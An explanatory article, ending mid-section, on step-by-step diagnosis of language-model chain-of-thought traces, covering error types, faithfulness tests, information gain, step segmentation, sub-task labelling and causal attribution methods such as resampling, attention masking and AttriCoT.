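# Step-by-step diagnosis of chain-of-thought reasoning: finding which steps produced an answer and which sub-tasks a model has not learned

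## What a step-by-step diagnosis is meant to find

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering a question that takes several operations. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a trace. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) explains that a single pass through the network allows only a fixed depth of computation, whereas a model that writes down a partial result can build on it for as many steps as the problem takes. A person or another model can also check the trace.

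Step-by-step diagnosis uses that record to locate failures. It treats the trace as a series of steps, each of which carries out a kind of operation, or sub-task, such as addition. It usually starts from questions with a known correct answer, called the gold answer.

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2025) give an example small enough to check by hand in the appendix of *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*. They showed Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, two solved examples and then asked it to compute 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y for new values of x and y. For x = 51290 and y = 90718, the model's trace and the correct values were as follows.

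| Step | The model wrote | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 3x | 153770 | 153870 |
| 2. 2y | 181436 | 181436 |
| 3. 3x + 2y | 335206 | 335306 |

Step 1 is off by 100 and step 2 is right. Step 3 adds their results correctly, so its total is also off by 100.

### Why the final answer is not enough

This trace scores zero if only the final answer is graded. So would a trace that computed both products correctly but added them wrong, or one that copied y incorrectly from the question. Each error needs a different fix, but an accuracy figure over thousands of such questions doesn't distinguish between them.

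Right answers are not reliable evidence of sound reasoning either. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models. They judged 130 to be correct throughout, found a wrong answer in 83, and found a right answer with a false step in the remaining 24, which is roughly one in six of the right answers. The false step may have been irrelevant to the conclusion, a second error may have cancelled it, or the model may have memorised the answer.

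The rate varies widely with the material. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check mathematical solutions from the open models of that time. Among solutions with a correct answer, the share with a faulty step ran from 3.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to 51.8% on the Olympiad-level Omni-MATH. In the arithmetic task of the worked example, Ton and colleagues found a wrong step and a right answer in only 1.2% of samples. A low rate is expected there, because an error in one product changes the sum unless another error offsets it. Some of the spread also comes from how the studies define an error. Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the validity of the solution, while Yeadon and colleagues did not call a plausible claim false merely because its support was incomplete. The difference between the physics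 and Omni-MATH figures is therefore not a reliable sign of progress.

These flawed successes matter in training as well as in evaluation. *PRO-Step* (2026) is about models that look up documents as they reason. When preferred training examples were selected by outcome alone, 19.8% of the chosen traces had a flawed intermediate step. Selecting with step scores reduced this to 10.7%. Another language model judged the traces, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

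### Three questions about the same step

For a line such as "3x = 153770", we can ask whether it is correct, whether the final answer depended on it, and whether the model has learned the operation it requires. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another, and each requires different evidence.

Step 1's correctness is easy to check by multiplying and comparing the results. Step 3 is harder to judge because it adds 153770 and 181436 correctly but makes a false claim about x and y. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. Step 1 contains a native error, a mistake made in the step itself. Step 3 is an accumulation error, which means it is valid in isolation but rests on at least one wrong premise. To tell the two apart, the method first links each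 step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. Step 3's premises are steps 1 and 2. Step 2 draws only on the question, so it stays correct despite the mistake in step 1.

Zheng and colleagues asked their annotators only for the earliest faulty step, because they regarded the correctness of anything after it as ambiguous. Yeadon and colleagues also recorded the first false step, partly to avoid a further, less reliable judgement about which step did the most damage. Even so, their annotators agreed far less often on the exact step than on whether the answer was right. This convention also leaves later errors unrecorded, which limits diagnosis. If Llama-3-8B had got both the multiplication and the addition wrong, a first-error label would have recorded only the multiplication. Repeated errors in earlier steps could therefore hide a weakness in addition.

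Validity is only one criterion for judging a step. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) sorts the existing criteria into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility, and notes that one step can fail several of them at once.

Reading the trace does not show whether the answer depended on a step, because that is a causal question. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish a trace's validity from its faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects what the model relied on. They propose changing a step that should affect the solution and checking whether the output changes as it should. In the worked example, the total is off by the same 100 as the product, so it looks as though the model used its own step 1. But a model that ignored the written product and recomputed 3x internally might make the same mistake again. One could check by replacing 153770 with 153870 and letting the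 model finish. If it then wrote 335306, the answer depended on step 1. If it wrote 335206 again, the written product probably had little effect on the answer.

Steps that have little effect on the answer seem to be common. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered numbers in traces and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, over 30% of the steps from the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 had almost no effect. They call such steps decorative. A correct step can be decorative, and step 1 here is very likely a wrong step with a strong effect. Correcting errors in decorative steps would make the trace more accurate but leave most of the answers unchanged.

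Even if step 1 is wrong and the answer followed from it, this does not show that the model never learned to multiply by 3.

Ton and colleagues define an unlearned sub-task in terms of basic operations that combine into larger tasks, much as arithmetic operations combine into a long calculation. They call a sub-task unidentifiable if it cannot be composed from the operations in the training data. A model cannot be expected to carry out any task that needs such a sub-task. This distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because a model that lacks addition needs training on it, while one that can add but sometimes makes mistakes may need only a second attempt or a checker.

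Psychometrics, the statistics of testing people, has long accounted for slips. *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) describes a standard model in which a student who has mastered every skill an item requires may still slip and answer it wrong, while a student who lacks one of those skills may guess correctly. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) apply the same model to language models. Each test item has one probability of a correct response if the language model has mastered all the required skills and another if it has not.

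One error is weak evidence that a model has not learned a skill. Suppose, for illustration, that a model which has learned to triple five-digit numbers still gets one in five wrong (Llama-3-8B got this step right on 80% of prompts), and that a model which has not learned it fails 99 times in 100. A wrong product is then only about five times as likely from the model without the skill. Someone who began 95% confident that the model could multiply by 3 should still be about 79% confident after seeing 153770. A single right product would be much stronger evidence, because six-digit products are hard to guess and a right one is 80 times as likely from the model with the skill.

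Whether a model has learned an operation can depend on the inputs. Ton and colleagues note that a model might add two-digit numbers accurately and fail on ten-digit ones, so a claim that it has learned addition should specify the range of numbers. The failing operation may also differ from the one the step names. The model wrote a 7 in the hundreds place instead of an 8, which is what column multiplication gives if a carry of 2 becomes a carry of 1. Language models don't necessarily multiply in columns, but if this one does something similar, its weakness is carrying, and extra practice at multiplying small numbers by 3 would not address it.

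### Probability and information in small numbers

Some diagnostics measure how much a step helps predict the gold answer, rather than judging what the step claims. Ton and colleagues take this approach, using a few quantities from information theory. They assume that each correct step should supply information that helps predict the answer.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, if a model splits 335306 into the tokens 335 and 306, and gives 335 a probability of 1/2 and 306 a probability of 1/4 after 335, the answer has a probability of 1/8.

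Products of many small numbers are a nuisance, so people take logarithms, which turn products into sums. In base 2 the log-probability of the answer above is −1 − 2 = −3. A log-probability is never above zero, and the nearer it is to zero, the more probable the answer. With the sign flipped it measures surprise, here 3 bits. (Machine-learning code usually takes natural logarithms instead, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

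Entropy is the average surprise when the probabilities are the true ones. With four equally likely answers, each has a probability of 1/4 and a surprise of 2 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits. If only one answer is possible, the entropy is zero.

Cross-entropy is the average surprise of a predictor whose probabilities may be wrong. Suppose the four answers are still equally likely, but the predictor gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which average 2.25 bits. This is 0.25 bits above the entropy because the predictor's probabilities are wrong. Cross-entropy is never lower than entropy, and one can estimate it without knowing the true probabilities by averaging the predictor's surprise at the gold answers over many questions.

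Mutual information is the average drop in the entropy of one thing when one learns another. Conditional mutual information is the drop that remains when one already knows a third. Imagine that the gold answer is the result of two fair coin tosses, so that it has 2 bits of entropy, and that a trace has three steps:

- Step 1 reports the first coin. The entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit.
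- Step 2 reports the first coin again. Alone it would be worth 1 bit, but given step 1 it is worth nothing.
- Step 3 reports the second coin, and the last bit of entropy goes.

The information gain of step j, for Ton and colleagues, is the conditional mutual information between the gold answer and that step, given the trace so far. With Y for the gold answer and X_j for the trace up to and including step j, they show that

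I(Y; X_j | X_{j−1}) = E[log p(Y | X_j)] − E[log p(Y | X_{j−1})],

where E stands for an average over many questions. In words, the gain is the average rise in the log-probability of the gold answer once the step is there to read. In practice a separate predictor supplies the probabilities, and the gain becomes a drop in its cross-entropy.

An average gain computed from true probabilities cannot be negative, but the change on a single trace can. In the worked example, if a predictor gave 335306 a probability of 1/16 after reading the question and 1/64 after reading the false product, the change at step 1 would be −2 bits. The addition in step 3 would probably lower the probability further because it gives a different total, even though the addition is valid. A low or negative gain therefore shows a lack of progress towards the gold answer, which is closer to what the survey calls utility.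 It does not show that the step broke a rule of arithmetic. A high gain does not show that the model under test used the step, because the probabilities come from a different model.

The values of x and y fix the answer, so for a perfect calculator the entropy is zero before step 1 and no step can add information. Steps add information only because real predictors cannot reliably do the whole calculation in one go, and writing down a product makes the rest easier. In practice, the method measures usable information, the part that a predictor of limited power can extract.

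### What each kind of diagnosis needs

The methods differ a good deal in what an evaluator must have to hand.

| Diagnosis | What it bears on | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels, or a model trained on them | Correctness | Judgements of individual steps |
| Outcome reward model (a classifier that predicts success from an unfinished trace) | Correctness, indirectly | Many traces, with gold answers |
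| Rollouts (completions sampled from a chosen point in a trace) | Correctness, indirectly | Gold answers, and sampling access that allows a restart mid-trace |
| Information gain | Progress towards the gold answer and, indirectly, learning | Traces, gold answers, a separate predictor's token probabilities, a sub-task name for each step |
| Altering a step | Dependence | An editable trace and, for the score of Zhao and colleagues, the model's own answer probabilities |
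| Searching the training data | Learning | The training data |

Step labels are the most direct evidence of correctness and the most expensive. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, but even they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts reviewed each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts didn't agree enough. A calculator can check sums like 3x + 2y for free, and Nwadike and colleagues recommend such mechanical checks wherever the domain allows them.

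Outcome reward models, rollouts and information gain are attractive because they need only gold answers, which are much easier to collect than step labels. The score that Zhao and colleagues use doesn't need gold answers, since it compares the model's answers before and after an edit.

Access to the model also limits diagnosis. Nwadike and colleagues point out that the developers of many frontier systems do not share weights or internal activations, so an outsider may have only the text. Information gain can still be estimated from the text, because the probabilities come from the evaluator's own predictor. Dependence is harder for an outsider to measure, because it requires editing the trace and making the same model continue from the edited version.

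Training data is the item on the list that evaluators are least likely to have. Without it, they can only infer from a model's behaviour that an operation was missing from it. Ton and colleagues infer this using only traces and gold answers, which requires assumptions about how a model behaves when a step needs an operation it never learned.

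## Dividing a trace into steps and naming the sub-tasks

Before scoring a trace step by step, an evaluator has to decide where each step begins and ends and which sub-task it carries out. The prompt in the arithmetic example asked for three numbered results, so each line of the answer is one step and every third line is an addition, but few traces are this orderly. Ton and colleagues list the need to sort steps by sub-task as a limitation of their method, though they add that outcome reward models and rollouts also require it for any conclusion about a particular sub-task.

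### Choosing the unit

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a step, as *TRACES* (2026) notes after comparing the usual ways of splitting a trace. The way a trace is split can distort results. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), models that score each step sometimes penalise valid reasoning merely because the trace was split at an awkward point.

The simplest rules divide a trace by layout or punctuation, which needs almost no computation and works on any model's output. A new line is a good boundary if the model writes one operation per line, but *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) points out that one sentence can run over several lines and one line can hold several steps. Splitting by sentence doesn't depend on layout, but a single step in mathematics often takes more than one sentence. The most common unit is the paragraph,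 the text between two blank lines, because reasoning models tend to put blank lines between thoughts unprompted. However, they also put blank lines inside code, derivations and lists of cases. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) therefore accepts a blank line as a boundary only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

A rule for dividing traces into steps can work for one model and fail for another. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which reproduces an earlier study, told models to put each step on its own line but split their answers at blank lines. If a model followed the instruction exactly, its answer appeared to have only one step. Exclusion rates ranged from 0.0% to 14.0% across four models, whereas the original study, which searched for step markers, excluded none.

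The model can also mark its own steps. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts for a heading before each step and gives no credit for steps if the trace lacks valid headings. Such markers can disappear with further training. In *ExpRL* (2026), a small model from the Qwen family wrote several markers per answer before further training, but afterwards many answers had one or none. Clipping long answers during training probably caused this, because a related model trained without clipping kept its markers. *PRPO* (2026) uses no markers and instead divides the trace where the model was least certain of its next token, which requires access to token probabilities.

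A second language model can also segment the trace after it is written, but it may tidy the text and could even correct the error under investigation. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) forbids its segmenter to merge, simplify or judge steps, but asks it to describe what the model is doing in each one, so the segmenter may still paraphrase. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) is stricter and requires that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original trace exactly, which a program can check quickly. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* avoids the problem by keeping the trace fixed and letting the segmenter decide only where to insert markers.

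### What happens when the boundaries move

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, tested three units on deductive arguments in which they had planted errors. They treated each claim, each sentence or the entire argument as one step, and measured how well their correctness scores picked out the arguments with errors. For one type of planted error, which they call a swap, the correlation was 0.28 with claims, 0.38 with sentences and 0.13 with the entire argument. Claims also did worse than sentences at revealing hallucinated content, and the entire argument did worse on every type of error, because only its final conclusion was then under test. (The comparison did not cover their separate measure of how informative a step is.)

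Sentences worked best as the unit to score, but how each sentence was divided into claims also mattered. The method splits a sentence into premises and a conclusion and checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. When Prasad and colleagues replaced their automatic division with one taken from the dataset's annotations, the correlation for swaps rose from 0.37 to 0.54. A sentence can therefore be a good unit to score but too large to show what went wrong.

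In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) taught models to divide their own reasoning into "chunks of thought." They first had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, segment correct solutions written by two smaller models. They instructed it that each chunk should serve one purpose and follow an unbroken line of logic, and that a new chunk should begin when the work enters a new phase, such as checking the answer. They kept only the segmentations that reproduced the original text exactly, then trained each small model on its own segmented solutions until it wrote the chunk markers itself.

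The number of steps per solution fell from 9.6 with blank-line splitting to 6.0 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model, while accuracy barely changed. Much of the reduction seems to come from keeping text in the same step as its equations. In one example, blank-line splitting separated "for the second term, we have:" from the formula it introduces.

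Xiong and colleagues also trained judges to evaluate steps, using labels derived from rollouts, and compared the two ways of splitting. When the judges learned by reinforcement learning (trying verdicts and being rewarded for correct ones), chunks raised the score for finding the first error on ProcessBench from 32.4 to 36.1 under one labelling rule and from 31.0 to 36.2 under another. When the judges learned by imitating fixed labels, the scores hardly changed. These results are for the smaller model, so they are modest evidence that better boundaries help, and only with some kinds of training.

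Self-segmentation requires extra training, which changes the model being diagnosed. The training solutions were all correct, so the model may divide failed solutions less well. A developer might accept these drawbacks, but an evaluator diagnosing a model as released should segment its traces after the model has written them. For sub-task diagnosis, the most useful unit is probably the shortest stretch of text that completes one operation.

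### Making a list of sub-tasks

A person can list the sub-tasks for arithmetic in a minute. Ton and colleagues used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and had GPT-4 assign one of the four to each step of its GSM8K solutions. They suggest lists for other fields but did not test them. In Blocks World, a planning puzzle about piles of blocks, the sub-tasks would be moves such as stacking and unstacking. For commonsense questions, they would be causal, temporal and spatial reasoning. These categories are much vaguer, and two annotators could easily disagree about whether "the glass fell and then broke" is causal or temporal.

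Competition mathematics involves too many operations for a list made by hand. Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, had GPT-4 produce one in three passes:

1. GPT-4 gave each training question a skill name and a reason for it. This produced about 500 names for GSM8K and 5,000 for MATH.
2. It grouped similar names into broader skills, leaving 22 for GSM8K and 117 for MATH.
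3. It went back over the questions and gave each one a skill from the shorter list.

The method assigns one skill to each whole question, though Didolkar and colleagues acknowledge that a question often needs secondary skills too. In one of their examples, the model applied the right counting method but got the number of diagonals of a hexagon wrong, and a counting label would not identify that error. Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training, a later method for building training data, also starts from skill lists of this kind. For diagnosis, an evaluator could run the same three passes on individual steps.

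GPT-4 answered 53.9% of MATH questions correctly when it saw solved examples with the same skill label as the question, and 50.3% when the examples shared only a broad topic such as algebra. This is good evidence that the labels group similar questions, but it doesn't show that each label picks out one operation that a model either has or lacks. The GSM8K list includes both "multiplication_and_addition" and "addition_and_multiplication", and it has percentage calculation in both the singular and the plural. Anyone using the list should first merge such duplicates and split the compound labels.

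### How fine the labels should be

One GSM8K problem in the appendix of Ton and colleagues' paper is about Julie, who is reading a 120-page book. She read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, and tomorrow she wants to read half of what remains, which is 42 pages. For their experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the solution with a wrong multiplication.

| Step as written | Correct value | Coarse label | Operation | Fine label |
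|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 2 = 46 | 24 | Arithmetic | Multiplication | Doubling a two-digit number of pages |
| 12 + 46 = 58 | 36 | Arithmetic | Addition | Adding two days' reading |
| 120 − 58 = 62 | 84 | Arithmetic | Subtraction | Finding the pages left in a book |
| 62 ÷ 2 = 31 | 42 | Arithmetic | Division | Halving the remaining pages |

Only the multiplication is a native error, since the other steps are right given the numbers they start from. If 200 problems of this shape had the same pattern of errors, the model would get 600 of 800 steps right under the coarse label, or 75%, and would seem to make occasional mistakes on every kind of step. Sorting the steps by operation would show that it gets all 200 multiplications wrong and makes no mistakes on the other steps.

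The fine labels could spread the 800 steps over, say, 400 names with two steps each. The failure at multiplication would then appear as 100 small, seemingly unrelated failures. There would also be false alarms. A model that had learned every operation but made random errors on one step in five would get both steps wrong for 4% of the names, so about 16 sub-tasks would score zero by chance.

Narrow skill labels leave few questions for testing each skill. The 5,000 names for MATH covered 7,500 questions, an average of 1.5 each, while the 117 broader skills have about 64 each. But merging labels can discard the operation that matters. GPT-4 first labelled a question about a circle inscribed in a triangle as understanding triangle properties and calculating a circle's radius, but only "understanding_of_triangles" remained after the merge. It makes sense to keep both the narrow and broad labels,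 look for failures at the broader level and then split the suspect label. If a model scores badly on multiplication, for example, the next step might be to compare products that need a carry with products that don't.

The label should also name the operation the problem required at that point, even if the model performed a different one. Suppose the model had read "twice as many" as 12 + 2 = 14. The sum is correct, so an annotator who went by the plus sign would record a successful addition and miss the model's failure to recognise that it needed to multiply.

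### Backtracking, crowded steps and missing ones

Long traces from reasoning models include false starts, repeated checks and changes of plan. Xiong and colleagues observed that splitting at blank lines breaks the traces of most open reasoning models into more than 150 pieces, each only about 30 tokens long. They did not test their chunks on such traces. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) addresses this fragmentation by replacing all line breaks with spaces and having a language model divide the text again.

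Some studies merge steps to save computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines neighbouring steps if a trace has more than 100. Merging is reasonable when estimating influence, but when labelling sub-tasks it can put an addition and an unrelated division under one label. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* capped its traces at eight units and put all the remaining text in the last unit, which made the final scores of long and short traces impossible to compare.

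Repetitions and abandoned attempts should stay in the record as separate steps, as *SCOPE-RL* requires. They need a second label for their role, such as first attempt, check or correction. If a model writes 12 × 2 = 46 and later corrects it to 24, both steps are multiplications, and the second is evidence that the model can multiply. Labelling only the first attempt would lose that evidence. Ton and colleagues similarly distinguish a dead end that the model recovers from and an operation it never learned.

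Other steps carry out several operations at once. In another of the rewritten GSM8K solutions, a shop gives away one ice cream for every five it sells, and a single line calculates the total as (5 + 1) × (50 ÷ 5) = 6 × (50 ÷ 5) = 6 × 10 = 72. Giving the line three labels would leave it unclear which operation failed. Cutting the line before each equals sign solves this, because the addition, division and multiplication are then completed in separate pieces. The error is in the multiplication, which should have given 60. If a step can't be cut this way, it is better to record all its operations and leave it out of the scores for any one of them.

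The hardest operations to label are those the model never wrote down. If the model had written only "Julie has 84 pages left, so she should read 42", it would have doubled, added and subtracted without showing it. Segmentation cannot recover these hidden operations. A labeller can compare the step with a worked solution and note which operations it skipped, but success at the visible division is little evidence about each hidden one. If the evaluator suspects a particular sub-task, a cleaner approach is to ask for each intermediate result by number, as in the 3x + 2y prompt. That may change how the model solves the problem, so the evaluator should report the change of prompt.

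### Checking the labels

Boundaries and labels need separate checks. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) shows a useful way to check boundaries. Its automatic splitter looks for words such as "therefore", numbering and sentence endings. On 350 human-annotated traces, its step count was within one of the annotators' count 91.1% of the time, and its boundary F1 was 0.87. F1 combines the share of the splitter's cuts that the annotators also made with the share of the annotators' cuts that the splitter found. It is more informative than the step count because a splitter can produce the right number of steps while cutting in the wrong places. In its most useful check, the study reclassified the steps using the human boundaries, and fewer than 4% of the labels changed. Those labels were not for arithmetic operations, so the result may not apply to sub-tasks.

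Two people should label the same sample independently, without seeing whether the final answers were right. Raw agreement can overstate their consistency, because some of it happens by chance. If both people give label A to 90% of steps and label B to the other 10%, they would agree on 82% of steps by chance. Actual agreement of 91% is then only halfway from chance to perfect, and Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.5.

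Average agreement across all labels can also hide one unreliable label. Suppose a model fails every multiplication, but 20 of the 100 steps labelled as multiplication are really additions that it got right. The model would appear to multiply correctly 20% of the time, so it would seem to have partly learned an operation it has not learned at all. Researchers should therefore report agreement for each label and spot-check any label that the diagnosis singles out. If they check 50 randomly chosen steps with that label and find none mislabelled, the share of mislabelled steps is probably below 6%.

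Reading a few solutions can reveal where a dataset doesn't match its description, as the examples that Ton and colleagues published show. Every multiplication in their rewritten GSM8K data should be wrong, but one solution has 40 × 2/5 = 16, which is correct. GPT-4 may have treated this step as taking a fraction rather than multiplying. They also report filtering the data so that multiplication, subtraction and addition never occur in the same solution, but the solution to the problem about Julie contains all three. The description of the filter may be imprecise, or the labels may have missed some additions. Relabelling a few dozen solutions by hand would show which.

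## Tracing an answer back to the steps it depended on

A labelled trace records what the model did at each step, but not which steps affected the answer. To find that out, we can intervene by changing part of the trace, keeping the rest fixed as far as possible, and checking whether the answer changes. Replacing 153770 with 153870 in the 3x + 2y example would be one such intervention.

An evaluator can also cut the trace short, have the model rewrite it from some point, delete a step, or stop the model from reading that step. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the answer depended on the same step.

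### Stopping the model early or letting it start again

The simplest intervention is to interrupt the model after each step and make it answer immediately. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) added the opening of a final answer after each sentence and sampled 100 answers at each point. They scored each sentence by how much the answers just after it differed from those just before it.

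Their measure of difference is the KL divergence, the amount by which cross-entropy exceeds entropy (0.25 bits in the earlier example). For two distributions p and q over possible answers a,

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)].

It is zero if the distributions match, and it grows as p favours answers that q makes rare.

Forced answers can understate the importance of a decision. If a model has just decided to convert a number to decimal, it can't yet give the result of the conversion, so its forced answer may be no better than before the decision. The decision then scores near zero even if every later step depends on it.

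Bogdan and colleagues therefore preferred to let the model finish. For each sentence S, they sampled 100 rollouts that kept S and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence T in its place. They set aside the rollouts in which T meant much the same as S and computed

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T differs from S) ‖ p(answer | S) ].

The same rollouts can also be used to score correctness by counting how many reach the gold answer. An embedding model turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and two sentences counted as different if their similarity was below 0.8, the median in the data.

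Suppose 75% of the rollouts with a sentence end in the answer 19 and the rest in 20, and the shares are reversed without the sentence. The sentence's importance is then 0.79 bits. It would be the same if the sentence had shifted the answers from mostly 19 to mostly 20, so accuracy is also needed to tell whether the sentence helped.

The two answers come from a real case, in which a model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with a shortcut, counting four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has three digits rather than four. Accuracy among the rollouts fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which proposed converting the number to decimal first. Bogdan and colleagues print five alternatives to sentence 13, and only the two that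 began converting the whole number led to the right answer. Forcing the model to answer does not reveal the importance of sentence 13.

The two methods also give different results for which kinds of sentence matter. Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight kinds. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers. Under resampling, plans and expressions of doubt (such as a decision to backtrack) had larger effects than calculations or recalled facts, although calculations made up about a third of all sentences.

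This small study covered 10 MATH problems, with one right and one wrong trace for each. The traces came from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek. The model solved each problem between 25% and 75% of the time. When Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling on the same problems with the smaller R1-Distill-Llama-8B, plans and doubts again scored higher than calculations and facts. The ranking is a reasonable guess for hard mathematics, but results from two related models on 10 problems are weak evidence about other domains.

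A calculation can get a low score even when the answer depends on it. Once a model starts to work out 6 × 65536, it will write 393216 in nearly every rollout, so resampling rarely produces a different result to compare. This is a serious drawback when the suspected problem is an operation the model never learned. If a model gets a certain product wrong every time, accuracy is zero whether the rollouts keep the step or replace it, so the step looks harmless. To measure how the error affects accuracy, the evaluator has to write in the right product by hand.

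The filter for meaning can also fail on arithmetic. An embedding model would probably rate "3x = 153770" and "3x = 153870" as nearly identical, though only one is right. Comparing the numbers themselves is better for such steps.

Sampling noise can also make a sentence look important. With 100 rollouts in each condition and accuracy near 50%, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance. Sometimes the filter leaves fewer than 10 rollouts, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates then become unreliable. Because KL divergence is never negative, noise alone gives every sentence a positive score. Splitting the rollouts from one condition in half and comparing the halves shows how high scores can get by chance.

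### Blocking the model from reading a step

A language model predicts each token by drawing on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token of the same trace. They averaged these changes over the tokens of a later sentence to estimate the blocked sentence's direct effect on it. Resampling measures the total effect, including any effect that passes through the sentences in between.

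In the base-16 trace, this method linked the doubt in sentence 12 to sentence 43, which states that the decimal route gives 19, and to sentence 66, which suggests that leading zeros explain the discrepancy. It also linked the decimal value, 419430, to the later sentences that check it.

Masking and resampling scores for how much one sentence affects another are only weakly correlated. The rank correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, but it averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlation suggests that both methods detect something real, but it is too weak to justify trusting either one about a single pair of sentences.

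They also measured attention without blocking it. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, focus on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Measuring this takes very little computation, but attention alone doesn't establish a causal effect. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, chosen for this narrow focus, cut accuracy from 64% to 28%, while disabling other heads from the same layers cut it to 37%. With 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 49% for the narrowly focused heads and 53% for the others, a gap well within the margin of error.

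### Deleting one step at a time

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so running 100 rollouts from every sentence means 14,400 rollouts per trace. If each rollout is half as long as the trace, diagnosing one answer requires generating about 30 million tokens.

AttriCoT avoids writing any new text. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the question and the trace into units of any chosen size and then proceed as follows:

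1. They remove one unit and leave everything else in place.
2. The model reads the shortened text once. This single pass gives the log-probability of every remaining token, and they take the mean over each unit.
3. After doing this for every unit, they fit a linear model to the results.

For unit t, the linear model is

mean log p(unit t) ≈ γ_t + Σ β_{u,t} · present(u),

where the sum runs over the units of the question and the earlier units of the trace, and present(u) is 1 if unit u is in the text and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient β_{u,t} is the influence of u on t. With one removal at a time and no penalty on the coefficients, the fit is exact, and β_{u,t} is just the drop in the mean log-probability of t when u disappears. The linear model starts to do real work only if some of the removals take out several units at once.

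Each pass measures how removing one unit affects every later unit, so a table covering every pair takes only as many passes as there are units. A trace of 144 sentences takes about 150 passes, in which the model reads some 600,000 tokens. The table also includes the question, which helps catch copying errors, since a misread value of y should trace back to the sentence that gave it. Wei and colleagues call the method black-box because it doesn't touch the model's internals, but it needs the model's log-probabilities for text supplied to it, which many commercial services don't provide.

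The scores resemble information gain, but they come from the model under test and are computed on the text it wrote, whether right or wrong.

Wei and colleagues evaluated the scores with perturbation curves. For a given unit, they removed up to 20% of the earlier units one at a time, starting with those a method ranked as most influential, and plotted how far the unit's log-probability fell. A good ranking makes it fall early and steeply, so a larger area under the curve is better. They ran this test on four open-weight reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, comparing AttriCoT with the better of two versions of the masking method from *Thought Anchors*.

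| Dataset | Subject | AttriCoT's area relative to masking, across four models |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 3% to 19% larger |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 10% to 17% larger |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from 14 fields | 9% to 16% larger |
| GPQA-Diamond | PhD-level science | 12% to 21% larger |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | From 0.2% smaller to 4% larger |

AttriCoT came first in 19 of the 20 comparisons, although its lead on the logic puzzles was negligible. The test favours it somewhat, because the curves measure what AttriCoT estimates, the fall in log-probability after removals, whereas masking estimates changes in the whole distribution of tokens. Language models are apparently poor judges of which steps a trace depended on. On GSM8K, AttriCoT's area was 41% to 131% larger than the best result from asking a language model to rank the units by importance.

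### When a later step repeats the deleted one

Deleting one step at a time fails when the trace contains the same information twice. Suppose that a model solves the problem about Julie's 120-page book correctly and writes

1. 12 × 2 = 24 pages today.
2. 12 + 24 = 36 pages so far.
3. 120 − 36 = 84 pages left.
4. So Julie still has 84 pages to read.

It then answers 42. The figures below are invented, but they show what one would expect.

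| Text before the answer | Log-probability of 42 |
|---|---|
| All four steps | −0.1 bits |
| Without step 3 | −0.1 bits |
| Without step 4 | −0.1 bits |
| Without steps 3 and 4 | −3.1 bits |

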